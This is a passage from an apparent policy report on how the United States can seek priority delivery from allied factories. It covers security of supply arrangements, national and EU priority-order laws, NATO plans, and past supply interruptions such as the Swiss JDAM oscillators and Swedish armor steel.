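Even so, the Canadian government has to choose to use its powers. Factories in Canada are subject to Canadian law, and an American rating has no direct force there, just as it has none in Sweden.

### Who has signed

The table gives the date of each arrangement as precisely as official lists and announcements allow, along with the codes and company lists on the Department of War's page.

| Partner | Date of arrangement | Published code of conduct |
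|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1998 memorandum, with antecedents from 1950 | None |
| Italy | 2003 | Code and list of firms |
| Sweden | June 2003 | Code and list of firms |
| Netherlands | By 2008 | Code and list of firms |
| United Kingdom | By 2008, with a newer date of 2017 | Code and list of firms |
| Finland | 2007 | Code and list of firms |
| Australia | 2011 | None |
| Spain | 2015 | Code only |
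| Norway | 2018 | Code and list of firms |
| Latvia | Between 2021 and February 2023 | None |
| Japan | January 2023 | None |
| Denmark | February 2023 | None |
| Israel | Between February and October 2023 | None |
| Estonia | October 2023 | None |
| Lithuania | Late 2023 | None |
| South Korea | Late 2023 | None |
| Singapore | December 2023 | None |
| India | 2024 | None |
| Germany | October 2024 | None |

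Some of the dates given by the Congressional Research Service may not be when the arrangements began. It dates Sweden's arrangement to 1987, but that is the year of the procurement memorandum, and the governments added the supply annex only in 2003. Its 1978 date for the Netherlands may also be that of a procurement memorandum. It gives 2017 for the United Kingdom, which was already on the Department of Defense list in 2008, so the 2017 document probably replaced an earlier one. Its 2007 date for Finland is doubtful because Finland was not on the 2008 list.

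The number of partners, counting Canada, rose from five in 2008 to nine in 2021 and then more than doubled in a little over three years. None of the ten countries that joined after 2021 has a published code, so the Pentagon has ten more governments it can ask for help but no new public lists of companies that have promised to provide it.

BIS's November 2024 list contains Canada and 17 other countries but omits India, apparently by oversight. The Department of War's page includes India and links to the arrangement. Singapore was the seventeenth partner, according to the department, and Germany became the nineteenth in October 2024, so another country must have signed in between.

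As of March 2026, the page listed no partner newer than Germany. It did not list Taiwan, France or Poland, although France and Poland have other defense trade agreements with the United States.

### How the types of agreement compare

Hasik ranks American defense-industrial relationships by closeness. The closest are with members of the national technology and industrial base (NTIB), a category in US law that treats a few foreign countries' industries as part of America's own for defense planning. In 2021 it covered Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, and Congress has since added New Zealand. Countries with security of supply arrangements (SOSAs) come next, followed by the 25 countries that had reciprocal defense procurement memoranda in 2021. Twenty-one countries had quality assurance agreements, under which each government inspects goods in its own country's factories on the other's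 behalf.

This order does not reliably predict who will deliver first. Congress alone decides NTIB membership, and the other country promises nothing in return. Hasik calls membership a signal to American procurement officials that they should trust the country's industry. It may well lead to more contracts and closer ties before a crisis, but an American buyer whose parts are late cannot use it to ask for them sooner.

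A procurement memorandum helps a foreign company compete for a contract. In the US-Finnish agreement, published in Finland's legal database, Finlex, the two governments seek "fair and equitable opportunities" for each other's companies in defense procurement. These memoranda also let the Pentagon exempt a partner's goods from "Buy American" rules. A Finnish company that wins a contract this way still decides which customer to serve first, though the SOSA or the contract may give it a reason to choose the Americans. A quality assurance agreement helps later, when the goods are ready for inspection.

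For priority delivery, the Canadian memorandum ranks highest because Canadian law can back a request. The SOSAs come next because they give the buyer an official to ask and, in some countries, companies that have already agreed to consider requests. The other agreements do not promise priority. A country can sign a higher-ranked agreement without first signing all the lower ones. South Korea, for example, had a quality assurance agreement but no procurement memorandum in 2021, and it signed a SOSA two years later.

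## What can allied governments, the European Union and NATO require of manufacturers?

A security of supply arrangement (SOSA) gives the radar factory an official in Stockholm to ask for help, but the Swedish amplifier company can still refuse. Whether the government can force it to comply depends on Swedish law. Sweden's 1978 requisition act applies only in war, when war threatens, or in extraordinary conditions caused by a war elsewhere. At other times, the Swedish ministry can do little more than repeat the request.

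Most allied governments have strong powers over manufacturers for a war at home and weaker ones for peacetime. Legislators rarely wrote these laws with foreign customers in mind. The table lists the main powers in eight countries.

| Country | Main law | Trigger | Can it serve a foreign buyer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Defence Production Act | None | Yes, NATO and Commonwealth governments, if the cabinet authorizes it |
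| France | Defense code, article L.1339-2 | A defense purpose, with no declared emergency | Yes, a foreign state or international organization, after the French state |
| Germany | Economic Security Act of 1965 | State of defense or tension, consent of parliament, or an alliance decision | Perhaps, through an alliance decision |
| Netherlands | Goods Availability Act | Preparation for emergencies | Unclear; used for Dutch and European supply |
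| United Kingdom | Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | An emergency threatening serious damage in or to the country | No express provision |
| Japan | Self-Defense Forces Act, article 103 | An armed attack on Japan | No express provision for foreign orders |
| South Korea | Requisition Act; Price Stabilization Act | War or a similar emergency; a severe shortage or price surge | Mainly US forces in Korea, under a separate treaty |
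| Taiwan | All-Out Defense Mobilization Readiness Act | A presidential emergency decree | No express provision |

### France

France has the most explicit priority power of the eight, although it has no SOSA with the United States. Its military programming law of August 2023 lets the state order a company to perform a defense contract ahead of its other contracts. Under the text adopted by the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, the government can do this without a declared emergency if the purpose is to keep the armed forces operating, secure their supplies, honor France's international defense commitments or continue defense cooperation with other countries. The government must consult the company first, and the order must be proportionate.

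The order can set a new delivery date that overrides the one in the contract. Subcontractors at every level must give priority to any work essential to the contract. Unlike under DPAS, this duty applies even if buyers do not copy a rating onto their purchase orders, though someone would still have to tell a small supplier about the order.

France can fine a company that ignores a formal warning up to twice the value of the work, capped at 5 percent of the company's average annual turnover. For €10 million of amplifiers, the fine could reach €20 million if the company's turnover was at least €400 million. That is far above the American maximum, though French law has no prison term for disobeying a priority order. France compensates companies and their subcontractors for direct material losses.

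The French state cannot use this power to put its own defense contracts ahead of arms exports. A foreign air force waiting for French missiles therefore has some protection against losing its place to the French army. French industry depends heavily on exports, and customers would be less willing to buy if Paris could routinely delay their orders.

The French government can also order a French company to prioritize a contract with a foreign state or an international organization. Under the 2023 text, that contract still ranked behind French defense contracts. The French Parliament's *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026) widened this exception, so the foreign contract now ranks behind any contract linked to the French authority giving the order.

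The Pentagon could get second place in the queue at a French factory if the French government agreed. The radar factory in Ohio probably could not, because it is a private company and the article refers to contracts with states and international organizations. To use the French power, the Pentagon might have to buy the amplifiers itself and supply them to the Ohio factory. An American AI company ordering equipment from France would have the same problem.

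The 2026 law also strengthens supervision. The government may place a commissioner in a defense contractor to check, among other things, whether it is following priority orders. The commissioner attends board meetings and can demand technical and financial information. The law also lets the state order a wider range of companies to hold stocks of parts and materials, including for the armed forces' digital and energy equipment. Companies with such stocks have less need to seek priority over other buyers. The Sénat text capped the stocks at 24 months of military needs.

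Requisition is France's last resort. The cabinet can order it when there is a threat to the country's essential activities, population or territory, or one that could trigger France's international defense commitments. An attack on a NATO ally might be enough. The prime minister can also order it in urgent cases to protect defense interests. Anyone who refuses faces up to five years in prison and a fine of €500,000.

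French governments have been reluctant to go this far. Dupont (2024), in *L'indispensable réforme des réquisitions du Code de la défense*, lists only five decrees since 1959 that opened a right of requisition for the general needs of the nation. They concerned an attempted putsch, airlines, ships' crews and firefighting helicopters, and none concerned a factory's orders. In 1991 the government requisitioned Air France's services for the Gulf War, but the airline did most of the work under charter contracts, so very few requisitioned flights took place. The power to requisition may have made those contracts easier to agree on. In March 2024 the defense minister, Sébastien Lecornu, tried something similar over slow missile deliveries by publicly raising the possibility of using the new powers.

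### Canada

Canada's *Defence Production Act* (1985) lets the procurement minister do for an "associated government" anything the act allows for Canada itself, if the cabinet authorizes it. The term covers the United Kingdom, any other Commonwealth government, any NATO member, and any other country whose defense the cabinet considers vital to Canada's. The United States and Australia qualify automatically, while Japan and South Korea would each need a cabinet designation.

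Even without a war or emergency, the minister can buy defense supplies, stockpile materials, lend money for new plants and require companies to report what they make and what they could make. The Pentagon already buys most of its Canadian goods through the Canadian Commercial Corporation, a state-owned company that can act for the minister under the act.

Canada's Defence Production Act has no clear priority clause. Part 1, on procurement, does not provide for moving one contract ahead of another, which is surprising because Canada has the best reputation for backing American requests. The minister must "mobilize, conserve and coordinate" industrial facilities for defense, and the Government of Canada text also lets the cabinet make orders and regulations to carry out Part 1. Together these powers probably support a priority order, but a company that did not want to obey would have grounds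 to contest it in court.

Part 1 also has no general protection from liability like section 707. It limits what a company can claim when the government cancels a defense contract, but that limit would not help an Ontario amplifier maker whose civilian customer sued over a late delivery. The maker could rely on a clause in its sales contract, if it had one, or ask the government to cover the loss.

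Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 gives the cabinet a stronger power. The cabinet can declare an international emergency when coercion or serious force involves Canada and at least one other country, and can then control specified industries and their facilities. Parliament has to confirm the declaration, which lasts 60 days unless renewed. The Act could apply in a war involving Canada and its allies, but an AI race without coercion or force would be very hard to fit into the definition of an international emergency.

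### The Netherlands and Nexperia

The Dutch government has used its Goods Availability Act on a chipmaker. The original act allowed ministers to give orders to keep goods available in war, in danger of war or in related circumstances (Staatsblad, 1952). The present wording is looser and lets a minister give such orders "ter voorbereiding op noodsituaties" (in preparation for emergencies), according to a written question in the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2025). A minister can therefore act before an emergency begins, although the questioner asked which emergency the government had in mind.

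Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. Its chips are simple and cheap, but carmakers need them in large numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act to give himself power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) gave serious governance failures as the reason. The government believed the chief executive was improperly moving production assets, money and knowledge to a foreign entity, and feared that Europe would be unable to get the chips in an emergency.

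This was the first use of the act since 1952. Karremans kept it confidential because it was commercially sensitive, until third parties made it public on 12 October, he explained in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). In a letter published by the Ministerie van Economische Zaken, he said he had acted without instructions from any other country. He also told the Tweede Kamer, in answers to its questions, that he had designed the order not to interfere with normal production and exports.

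Exports stopped anyway because China imposed export controls on Nexperia's Chinese sites. Nexperia makes many of its silicon wafers in Europe but sends most of them to China for cutting and packaging, and the Dutch order had no force there. Carmakers began to run short of chips. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025) linked the expected return of supplies to a trade deal between the United States and China. On 19 November Karremans suspended the order. According to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch pause intervention at Nexperia after “constructive talks”* (2025), he said Nexperia no longer showed signs of the behavior that had prompted it.

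Some of Nexperia's directors had started a separate court case, which continued without the minister. An Amsterdam court had suspended the chief executive and put nearly all the shares under a trustee's management. In November 2026 it ordered further measures to protect Nexperia from interference by Wingtech, according to Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reported that the court-appointed officials were about to look for investors in a majority or minority stake.

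The minister's order was an attempt to keep a factory's equipment and knowledge in Europe, and the government justified it by Dutch and European needs. It did not move any customer ahead of another. Arguably, the same act also allows an order to keep goods available for an American ally, because the condition for using it does not specify who must benefit. But a Dutch minister would have to explain to parliament how such an order prepared the Netherlands for an emergency, and would have to expect retaliation from any country that could cut off a later stage of production.

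### Germany and the United Kingdom

Germany's Economic Security Act lets the federal government regulate the production and delivery of industrial goods for defense. Article 80a of the constitution allows this only in a state of defense, in a state of tension approved by two-thirds of the votes in parliament, or when parliament has specifically consented to using the law.

Article 80a also allows Germany to apply such laws on the basis of a decision by an international body under an alliance treaty, if the German government agrees. A decision by NATO's council could therefore give the government powers over German factories without a prior vote in the Bundestag, though the Bundestag could later end the measures. This might help in a war that the allies fight together, but it is very unlikely to help in an AI race, since NATO would first have to agree that the race called for defense measures.

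Under a separate German law, the Bundesleistungsgesetz, authorities can requisition services for foreign forces stationed in Germany under a treaty. An American brigade in Bavaria might get transport or repairs this way, but the law would be a poor basis for sending German components to the United States.

The British government does not routinely use any modern equivalent of DPAS. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows it to requisition property through emergency regulations. The emergency must threaten serious damage to people's welfare or the environment in the United Kingdom, or come from war or terrorism that threatens the country's security. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. Most weapons take much longer than that to produce, although ministers can make new regulations.

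In 1982 the British government also used an older power, the royal prerogative, to requisition merchant ships for the Falklands War. The prerogative lets ministers exercise certain powers in the Crown's name without a statute. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 recommended a Defence Readiness Bill that would give ministers reserve powers to mobilize industry, which suggests that the existing powers were considered inadequate.

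### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

An AI leader would most want priority in these three places, but their military powers are the hardest to use before a war. Article 103 of Japan's Self-Defense Forces Act lets the authorities take supplies and order companies to store them after the government has mobilized its forces against an armed attack on Japan. The 2015 security laws allow Japan to fight when an attack on a close partner threatens Japan's own survival, but article 103 does not cover that case. Japan could not use this power if the United States were fighting over Taiwan and nobody had attacked Japan.

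South Korea's Requisition Act applies in war or a comparable emergency, when the military needs land, goods or facilities for its operations. A 1991 treaty on wartime host nation support commits Seoul to help American forces who come to defend Korea. The treaty is well suited to supplying those forces with fuel and transport, but not to supplying a data center in Texas with memory chips.

Taiwan can requisition goods and facilities once the President issues an emergency decree to mobilize for war or a grave emergency. By then the chip plants might be under blockade or attack, in which case a priority order would not get chips off the island.

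Governments in the region have been much more willing to use their laws to address civilian shortages. In March 2020 Japan used a law from the 1973 oil crisis to direct mask makers to sell to the state, which sent the masks to Hokkaido. South Korea used its Price Stabilization Act to make factories sell 80 percent of their masks through public channels, and it stopped nearly all exports. In 2021 it used the same act when the country ran short of urea solution, which diesel trucks need to run cleanly.

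Those laws direct manufacturers in peacetime, but they exist to supply people at home. If chips became scarce enough for Seoul to use its act on them, Korean buyers would probably be served ahead of the American order. A government that can compel a factory can use that power to honor a foreign customer's request or to take the goods itself.

Governments can also attach conditions to subsidies. Japan required the advanced chip plants it subsidized, including TSMC's in Kumamoto, to keep producing for at least ten years and to try to raise output during shortages. Companies accept such terms in exchange for the money, so the government does not need an emergency to justify them. An American buyer benefits only if the terms favor allies.

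### The European Union's priority orders

The European Chips Act, in force since September 2023, contains the EU power closest to DPAS. The Commission can require certain chipmakers to accept a "priority-rated order" for products needed in a crisis and put it ahead of their other work.

The Commission can do this only after the Council, where the member governments vote, activates a crisis stage. The Council can activate it only when a serious disruption in the supply of chips or their inputs prevents the supply or repair of essential products in critical sectors, so a high chip price or a long waiting list would not be enough. Those sectors include defense, energy, health and digital infrastructure.

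The power to impose priority-rated orders in a shortage covers only plants with special status under the Chips Act and companies that accepted the possibility when they took public money. When the Commission approved €5 billion of German aid for a TSMC-led plant in Dresden in August 2024, for example, the plant's owners agreed to accept such orders. Older plants that sought neither the status nor the money generally have no such duty.

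The company receives a fair and reasonable price and is protected from contract claims under member state law if the order delays its deliveries to other customers. It can ask the Commission to reconsider if it cannot do the work or the order would cause it serious hardship. If it disobeys deliberately or through gross negligence, the Commission can impose daily penalties of up to 1.5 percent of its daily turnover, which is up to €15,000 per working day for a chipmaker with sales of €1 million a day. A company might accept the penalty for a while to keep supplying a much more valuable customer.

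The Council did not activate the crisis stage during the Nexperia shortage of 2025. Activation would have helped little, because the missing chips were in China and an order to a European plant could not have released them. Other European factories could have made some substitutes, but carmakers usually have to test and approve a new supplier's chips first. The Commission has been working on a revised law, Chips Act 2.0.

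Goods other than chips come under the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since 29 May 2026. Its priority-rated requests are weaker. After the Council has declared an emergency, the Commission may ask a company to prioritize an order for crisis-relevant goods, and the company can decline if it explains why. A company that accepts must fill the order ahead of its other contracts or risk a modest fine. Legislators wrote the act after the pandemic to keep goods moving within Europe, so European hospitals and emergency services are the most likely to benefit.

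Governments have been more protective of their arms makers. In May 2023 the Commission proposed the Act in Support of Ammunition Production, a regulation that included priority-rated orders. Member states objected to the Commission having a say over defense factories, and lawmakers removed that provision before adopting the regulation that July. The adopted version mainly provided €500 million in subsidies, and it expired in June 2025.

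The European Defence Industry Programme, which has a budget of €1.5 billion through 2027, revived the idea in December 2025 with more control for governments. It provides for two kinds of supply crisis, one in ordinary goods that weapons makers need, such as components and raw materials, and one in defense products themselves. The Council decides whether either kind of crisis exists, and the Commission can then help a member state that is struggling to get its order filled. Giving that order priority is a last resort, and some of the duties are backed by financial penalties. The country where the factory is located keeps a strong say, particularly over weapons.

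These laws mainly benefit EU members and closely associated countries such as Norway. The United States has no right to ask for an order under any of them. It could gain indirectly if a European government gave priority to its own order for parts of a jointly produced weapon.

### Would an EU order outrank an American request?

Suppose a chip plant in Dresden has agreed to help the Pentagon under Germany's SOSA, and the Commission then sends it a priority-rated order for the same month's output. The plant must put the Commission's order first. The Chips Act is an EU regulation, so it is directly binding in Germany, and it gives priority-rated orders precedence over a company's other obligations under private and public law. Those obligations include the Pentagon's purchase contract, and the SOSA cannot change this because it is not binding.

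The EU Chips Act provides for this kind of clash. A chipmaker in the EU must tell the Commission if it is subject to another country's priority order. If the foreign order seriously affects Europe's critical sectors, the Commission may require the company to put European orders first, even if the company never took a subsidy. The rule applies most clearly to a binding foreign order. It might not cover a request under a SOSA, which is voluntary, or an American-owned plant's decision to follow its parent's DPAS rating as company policy.

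Germany might try to protect the American order under Article 346 of the EU's main treaty, which lets a member state take measures it considers necessary for its essential security interests in the production of or trade in arms. This argument is reasonable for a missile guidance chip that Germany's own defense depends on, but weak for commercial AI processors. The German government would also have to be willing to make it while German factories were short of chips too.

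The conflict can arise only during a declared crisis. At other times, the Commission has no power to reprioritize orders, and the plant can fill American orders first if its contracts and its government allow it.

### NATO

NATO cannot set a factory's production schedule. Its members have agreed on several defense industry plans since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but each plan leaves production decisions to governments and companies.

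The Defence Production Action Plan, which leaders endorsed in Vilnius in July 2023 and updated in 2025, mainly aims to combine the allies' demand and make their equipment interchangeable. If six armies can fire the same artillery shell, a manufacturer can make one long production run and the armies can lend each other shells. At the Washington summit in July 2024, leaders added the Industrial Capacity Expansion Pledge, promising to expand their defense industries faster and share information about national plans. The other allies question a member that falls behind but do not penalize it.

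NATO also adopted a roadmap for securing defense supply chains in 2024, and that December it published a list of 12 critical raw materials, including gallium, germanium, tungsten and rare earths. The list can help governments decide what to stockpile, but it does not assign any ally a share of the materials, so two allies may still bid against each other for the same tungsten.

NATO influences manufacturers most directly by buying from them. The NATO Support and Procurement Agency places orders for members that choose to take part and pay. In January 2024 it arranged a contract worth about $5.5 billion to supply Germany, the Netherlands, Romania and Spain with up to 1,000 Patriot missiles, and the order supported a new production line in Germany. A large, long-term order gives a manufacturer a reason to add capacity, which may help buyers more than priority over other customers would. But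 the agency has to wait its turn like any other customer unless a government intervenes.

Some national laws let a government step in on NATO's behalf, but the government decides whether to do so. France could order a French company to put the agency's contract ahead of most others because the agency belongs to an international organization. A NATO decision could allow Germany to use its Economic Security Act. BIS could approve a DPAS rating for a NATO contract placed in the United States.

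### Agreements among Europeans

European governments have sought commitments from each other similar to those the Pentagon obtains through its SOSAs. France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom signed a framework agreement in 2000, when their arms companies were merging and each country feared losing factories to another. The agreement is a treaty, so it is legally binding, unlike most SOSAs. The six agreed not to obstruct supplies to each other needlessly, and to consult quickly when one of them needs defense goods in an emergency. They must still act through their own laws, and the duty to consult does not guarantee that the goods will be supplied.

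The European Defence Agency, which helps EU governments cooperate on military equipment, runs a looser scheme. Since 2006, participating governments have promised to do what they can for one another when a military operation creates an urgent need. A 2014 code of conduct on prioritization relies on governments persuading their companies. In 2015, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden signed a defense-industrial agreement that builds on one from 2001 and includes cooperation on security of supply.

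These agreements give the Swedish amplifier company more governments' requests to consider. In a war around the Baltic, Finland and Norway, as neighbors in the same fight, could ask the Swedish government for the same amplifiers that the radar factory wanted by June. Sweden's annex with the United States would allow Sweden to supply them first.

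## What have the arrangements delivered so far?

Swedish officials have probably never had to make such a choice under the annex, because nobody seems to have invoked it. In 2021 Hasik tried to find out how often the United States and its nine partners at the time had used their SOSAs, and concluded that they had almost never tested them. Supply problems did arise, but people solved them mostly by other means.

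### What the officials remembered

Hasik read the texts of the arrangements, interviewed diplomats and defense officials in and around Washington, and studied the few recent cases in which the US military had nearly lost a foreign supply. He learned little from the texts and more from the interviews, partly because he had found people who ought to know. Five had run the Pentagon's industrial policy office or one of its predecessors, and a sixth, Ken Krieg, had been the Pentagon's head of acquisition. Two others worked at FMV, the Swedish agency that would receive an American request for amplifiers.

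He also reached representatives of most of the nine partner countries. All of them, including some who asked not to be named, said that as far as they could tell, nobody had ever invoked the arrangements. Pieter-Henk Schroor, a Dutch attaché who chaired a group of defense attachés from 25 countries, thought the arrangements were valuable but said "they are never tested".

"As far as they could tell" is a real limitation, because attachés usually spend only a few years in Washington, and one who arrived in 2018 might not know about a request from 2005. The officials may also have had something formal in mind when they talked about invoking an arrangement. If someone at the Pentagon called a colleague in Stockholm about a late part and they resolved the problem, neither may have thought of it as using the annex. Hasik believes that officials dealt with most bilateral supply problems this way,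 in working-level talks that were rarely newsworthy.

Only three serious interruptions in supplies for US military production seem to have become public in the twenty years before Hasik's study. For each one, Hasik looked at how the buyer found the supplier, what the contract secured, and who could restart deliveries. He also described an earlier success in New Zealand.

### Parts for guided bombs, 1999 and 2003

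The New Zealand case and the first of the interruptions both concern the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a family of GPS-guided bombs. In 1999 the US Air Force was preparing its first JDAMs for the war over Kosovo. Boeing was making only a few, and the Air Force asked how quickly it could make more. The bottleneck was the tuning crystals in the GPS receivers, which have to age before they keep time steadily enough.

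Navman, a small private company in Auckland that made navigation equipment, had developed a way to age crystals about ten times faster than anyone else. Some Air Force officials were nervous about depending on a distant firm that had never supplied the US military, but they had no comparable alternative. Navman delivered enough crystals to keep the whole B-2 bomber wing supplied with bombs for the war. It was paid well, and the Air Force's head of procurement later flew to New Zealand to give the owners an award.

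New Zealand had no security of supply arrangement (SOSA) and has not signed one since. The Air Force didn't need one because it could solve the crystal shortage with an ordinary contract at a good price. Navman relieved the shortage by making crystals faster, which a priority order could not have done.

Four years later, a problem arose with the supply of Swiss parts for the same bombs. On 31 March 2003, less than two weeks into the invasion of Iraq, Nicolas Hayek, the president and majority owner of the watchmaker Swatch, told a subsidiary to stop shipping oscillators to Honeywell, which made GPS receivers for the JDAM. He worried that the company was sending war materials to a country at war, in breach of Swiss neutrality law.

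Honeywell and Boeing asked the US government for help, and American and Swiss officials began to talk. The Swiss government decided that the oscillators were dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Swiss law allowed companies to ship such goods to a country at war, so the Swatch subsidiary had to honor its contract. Shipments had resumed by 11 April.

Bomb production never stopped, because the manufacturers had enough parts in stock. Honeywell still had to act quickly, and it bought some oscillators from an American firm at nearly twice the price.

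Switzerland had a procurement memorandum with the United States but no SOSA. Hasik gives most of the credit to the contract and a little to the Swiss government, but this probably understates the government's role. If it had classified the oscillators as military goods, the contract would have helped very little, and a SOSA would have faced the same legal obstacle. The stocks also helped by giving officials time to decide.

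Some members of Congress were much less patient. Duncan Hunter, a Republican from California, proposed an amendment that would effectively have barred all foreign firms from supplying critical weapon components. It would have shut out companies like Navman because of an interruption that had not deprived the Air Force of any bombs.

### Armor steel from Sweden, 2007–08

In 2007 the United States sent more troops to Iraq and rushed to equip them with mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicles, or MRAPs. The worst bottleneck was steel plate for the armor. An executive at the arms company BAE Systems estimated that building 1,000 vehicles a month would take 4,000 tons of steel a month.

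The Pentagon had certified only two American suppliers of the three-eighths-inch plate. Only one of them, International Steel Group, was operating when the war began. It made 6,500 tons in 2003 and 35,000 tons in 2004. According to a business school case that Hasik quotes, the Pentagon now wanted 21,000 tons a month, so the supplier's 2004 output would have lasted about seven weeks.

The figure of 21,000 tons a month looks too high for MRAPs alone, since it would armor more than 5,000 vehicles at four tons each. It may include armor for other vehicles or describe a short peak. There was a shortage on either estimate, because even 4,000 tons a month comes to 48,000 tons a year, more than the supplier had made in 2004.

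Priority ratings were effective with the mills that already made the plate. A spokesman for Mittal, which by then owned International Steel Group, said the company had seen DX ratings on and off since 1980 and would respond as it had before. The other certified supplier belonged to Evraz, the largest steel producer in Russia. Both foreign-owned companies supported the war effort, according to Hasik.

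But a rating could not increase the amount of plate a mill could make, so the Pentagon needed more mills. William Greenwalt, who then ran the Pentagon's industrial policy office, asked other American steel companies to start producing armor-grade steel. They refused. When he looked into using the DPA to force them, lawyers across the industry "laughed at us", he told Hasik. The lawyers were confident because their companies did not already supply the Pentagon directly.

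Hasik traces this confidence to the Supreme Court's refusal to let President Truman seize the steel industry during the Korean War. The companies could also cite the DPAS exemption for items a firm does not supply, since these mills did not supply armor plate. That was a better argument than the one Greenwalt remembered, because ratings regularly reach companies that have no direct contract with the Pentagon. The government could have invoked the statute's broader wording, but a court case would have delayed the steel.

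Greenwalt's office had more success abroad, where it helped vehicle makers find steel in Israel, Germany and Sweden. The Swedish company SSAB was well known for its armor plate and had already supplied modest amounts to two MRAP producers, but it also had plenty of other orders, including steel for mobile phone towers in China. A SOSA is meant for roughly this situation, where the government is willing and the factory is capable but other customers are waiting.

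Sweden had a SOSA, but SSAB had not signed the code of conduct because defense was not its main business. The Americans got their steel after talks between the two governments, followed by a personal appeal to SSAB's chief executive, Olof Faxander, and a few phone calls. Greenwalt said of the allies, "When needed, they put our orders ahead of theirs."

The SSAB case is the best evidence that an American request can move an order forward in an allied factory. It is less clear how much the SOSA helped. The arrangement allows the Swedish ministry to approach a company outside the code, and officials who already knew each other through it may have found the conversation easier. But Hasik does not report that anyone invoked it, and the request finally succeeded through a direct appeal to one executive, who could have refused. He also doesn't say how much extra steel SSAB sent or how long its other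 customers waited, so the size of the favor is hard to judge.

One vehicle maker also took on Canada's Algoma Steel as a second supplier for components other than armor, in what seems to have been a normal purchase. About ten years later, lobbyists for the American steel industry persuaded President Trump to put tariffs on foreign steel in the name of national security.

### Aircraft parts from Mexico, 2020

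When the pandemic began, American state governors closed many businesses but soon agreed to treat military production as essential. The authorities in Mexico saw no reason to do the same for factories that made parts for American aircraft. The United States had come to depend on those factories much more than before, as the trade in parts grew from $1.3 billion in 2004 to $9.6 billion in 2019.

Contracts did not help this time because the Mexican government had closed the factories, and the companies could not lawfully reopen them. Mexico has long avoided military ties with the United States, and the two countries had neither a SOSA nor a procurement memorandum. Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, went directly to the Mexican leadership to explain which companies mattered and why. She wrote to the foreign minister rather than to either of the ministers responsible for the armed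 forces.

The factories appear to have reopened soon afterwards. Hasik thinks Mexico gave way because it feared that American manufacturers would move the work back to the United States. That is plausible, but he infers it mainly from how quickly the problem stopped appearing in the news. Mexico may also have had its own reasons for wanting its people back at work.

| Case | SOSA with the country? | Problem | What probably solved it |
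|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 1999 | No | Crystals took too long to age | A faster process and a good price |
| Switzerland, 2003 | No | The owner feared breaking neutrality law | A Swiss ruling that the parts were dual-use |
| Sweden, 2007–08 | Yes, but the company had not signed the code | The steelmaker had other customers | Talks between governments and a personal appeal |
| Mexico, 2020 | No | The government had closed the factories | Pentagon pressure and fear of losing business |

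Only the Swedish case involved priority in a queue, and there Sweden could favor the American order at the expense of some Chinese phone towers. The supplier's own country did not need the goods in any of the four cases, and the quantities were small except for the steel. The cases are encouraging about how friendly countries behave when helping requires little sacrifice, but they provide almost no evidence of how those countries would act if they had to give up something they needed.

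### Priority for foreign buyers in American factories

The best official figures cover requests from allies for priority in American factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2023 Annual Report* lists 40 official actions under DPAS in the year to September 2023, which were decisions on particular requests for special priorities assistance.

| Action, fiscal 2023 | Number |
|---|---|
| Ratings for Canadian military programs | 12 |
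| Ratings for other allied and foreign defense partners | 9 |
| Ratings for US government agencies | 6 |
| Ratings for a US national laboratory | 3 |
| Ratings for NATO | 2 |
| Ratings for US state and local authorities | 2 |
| Rating for an ally's critical infrastructure | 1 |
| Rating for a US company | 1 |
| Directives changing the order of rated work | 2 |
| Refusals | 2 |

Foreign buyers and NATO received 24 of the 36 ratings, partly because most American agencies can already rate their own orders and so seldom need to ask. Even so, allies do use the American system, and BIS usually approves the requests that reach it. It refused only two requests in total that year, both because a rating would not have solved the problem. The figures leave out any allied request that the Pentagon declined to sponsor.

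Canada received its 12 ratings under its 1998 memorandum, and it had also received 12 the year before. Ratings are harder to attribute to the SOSAs because BIS does not name the other countries, and some of the nine ratings for other defense partners may have gone to countries without a SOSA.

Many of the requests were about chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2022 Annual Report* lists 39 official actions, including 12 ratings for buyers who had trouble getting semiconductors. Three of those 12 went to foreign companies working for allied defense partners. In fiscal 2023, six of the 12 chip-related ratings supported allied partners or NATO. BIS thinks the true number may be higher because it cannot always identify the problem in an applicant's supply chain. The quantities were probably small by data center standards, since the chips were for weapons and other defense equipment.

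Foreign ratings are a tiny part of DPAS, which the same BIS reports put at roughly 300,000 rated contracts and orders a year. The Government Accountability Office's *Defense Production Act* (2025) gives more than 2.5 million ratings for fiscal years 2018 to 2024, or over 350,000 a year. Agencies place nearly all of these without asking BIS. One authorization can cover a large order, so the number of foreign ratings is a poor guide to the value of the goods.

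The figures also become harder to track after 2023. The main text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* covers the subjects that export control law requires and includes no count of DPAS actions.

None of these reports counts American requests to factories abroad, which go through the Pentagon. There seems to be no public data on how many requests the Pentagon has sent, how many the partners accepted, or how much sooner the goods arrived.

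### A "proven" tool

The Department of War described SOSAs as "a proven supply chain tool" when Singapore signed one in December 2023. The full announcement, reprinted by Defense and Munitions, contains no example of an order that arrived sooner because of a SOSA. In it, William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, described what the new arrangement would make possible.

Announcements of this kind usually include few case histories, so the omission proves little by itself. But the Pentagon does not track the average time Korean requests save. If it doesn't measure the effect for other partners either, it would struggle to support the word "proven" even in private.

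There seems to be no published case from the war in Ukraine of an allied factory moving an American order forward under a SOSA. This is surprising, because the war created long queues for munitions and parts, and several SOSA partners were among Ukraine's main suppliers.

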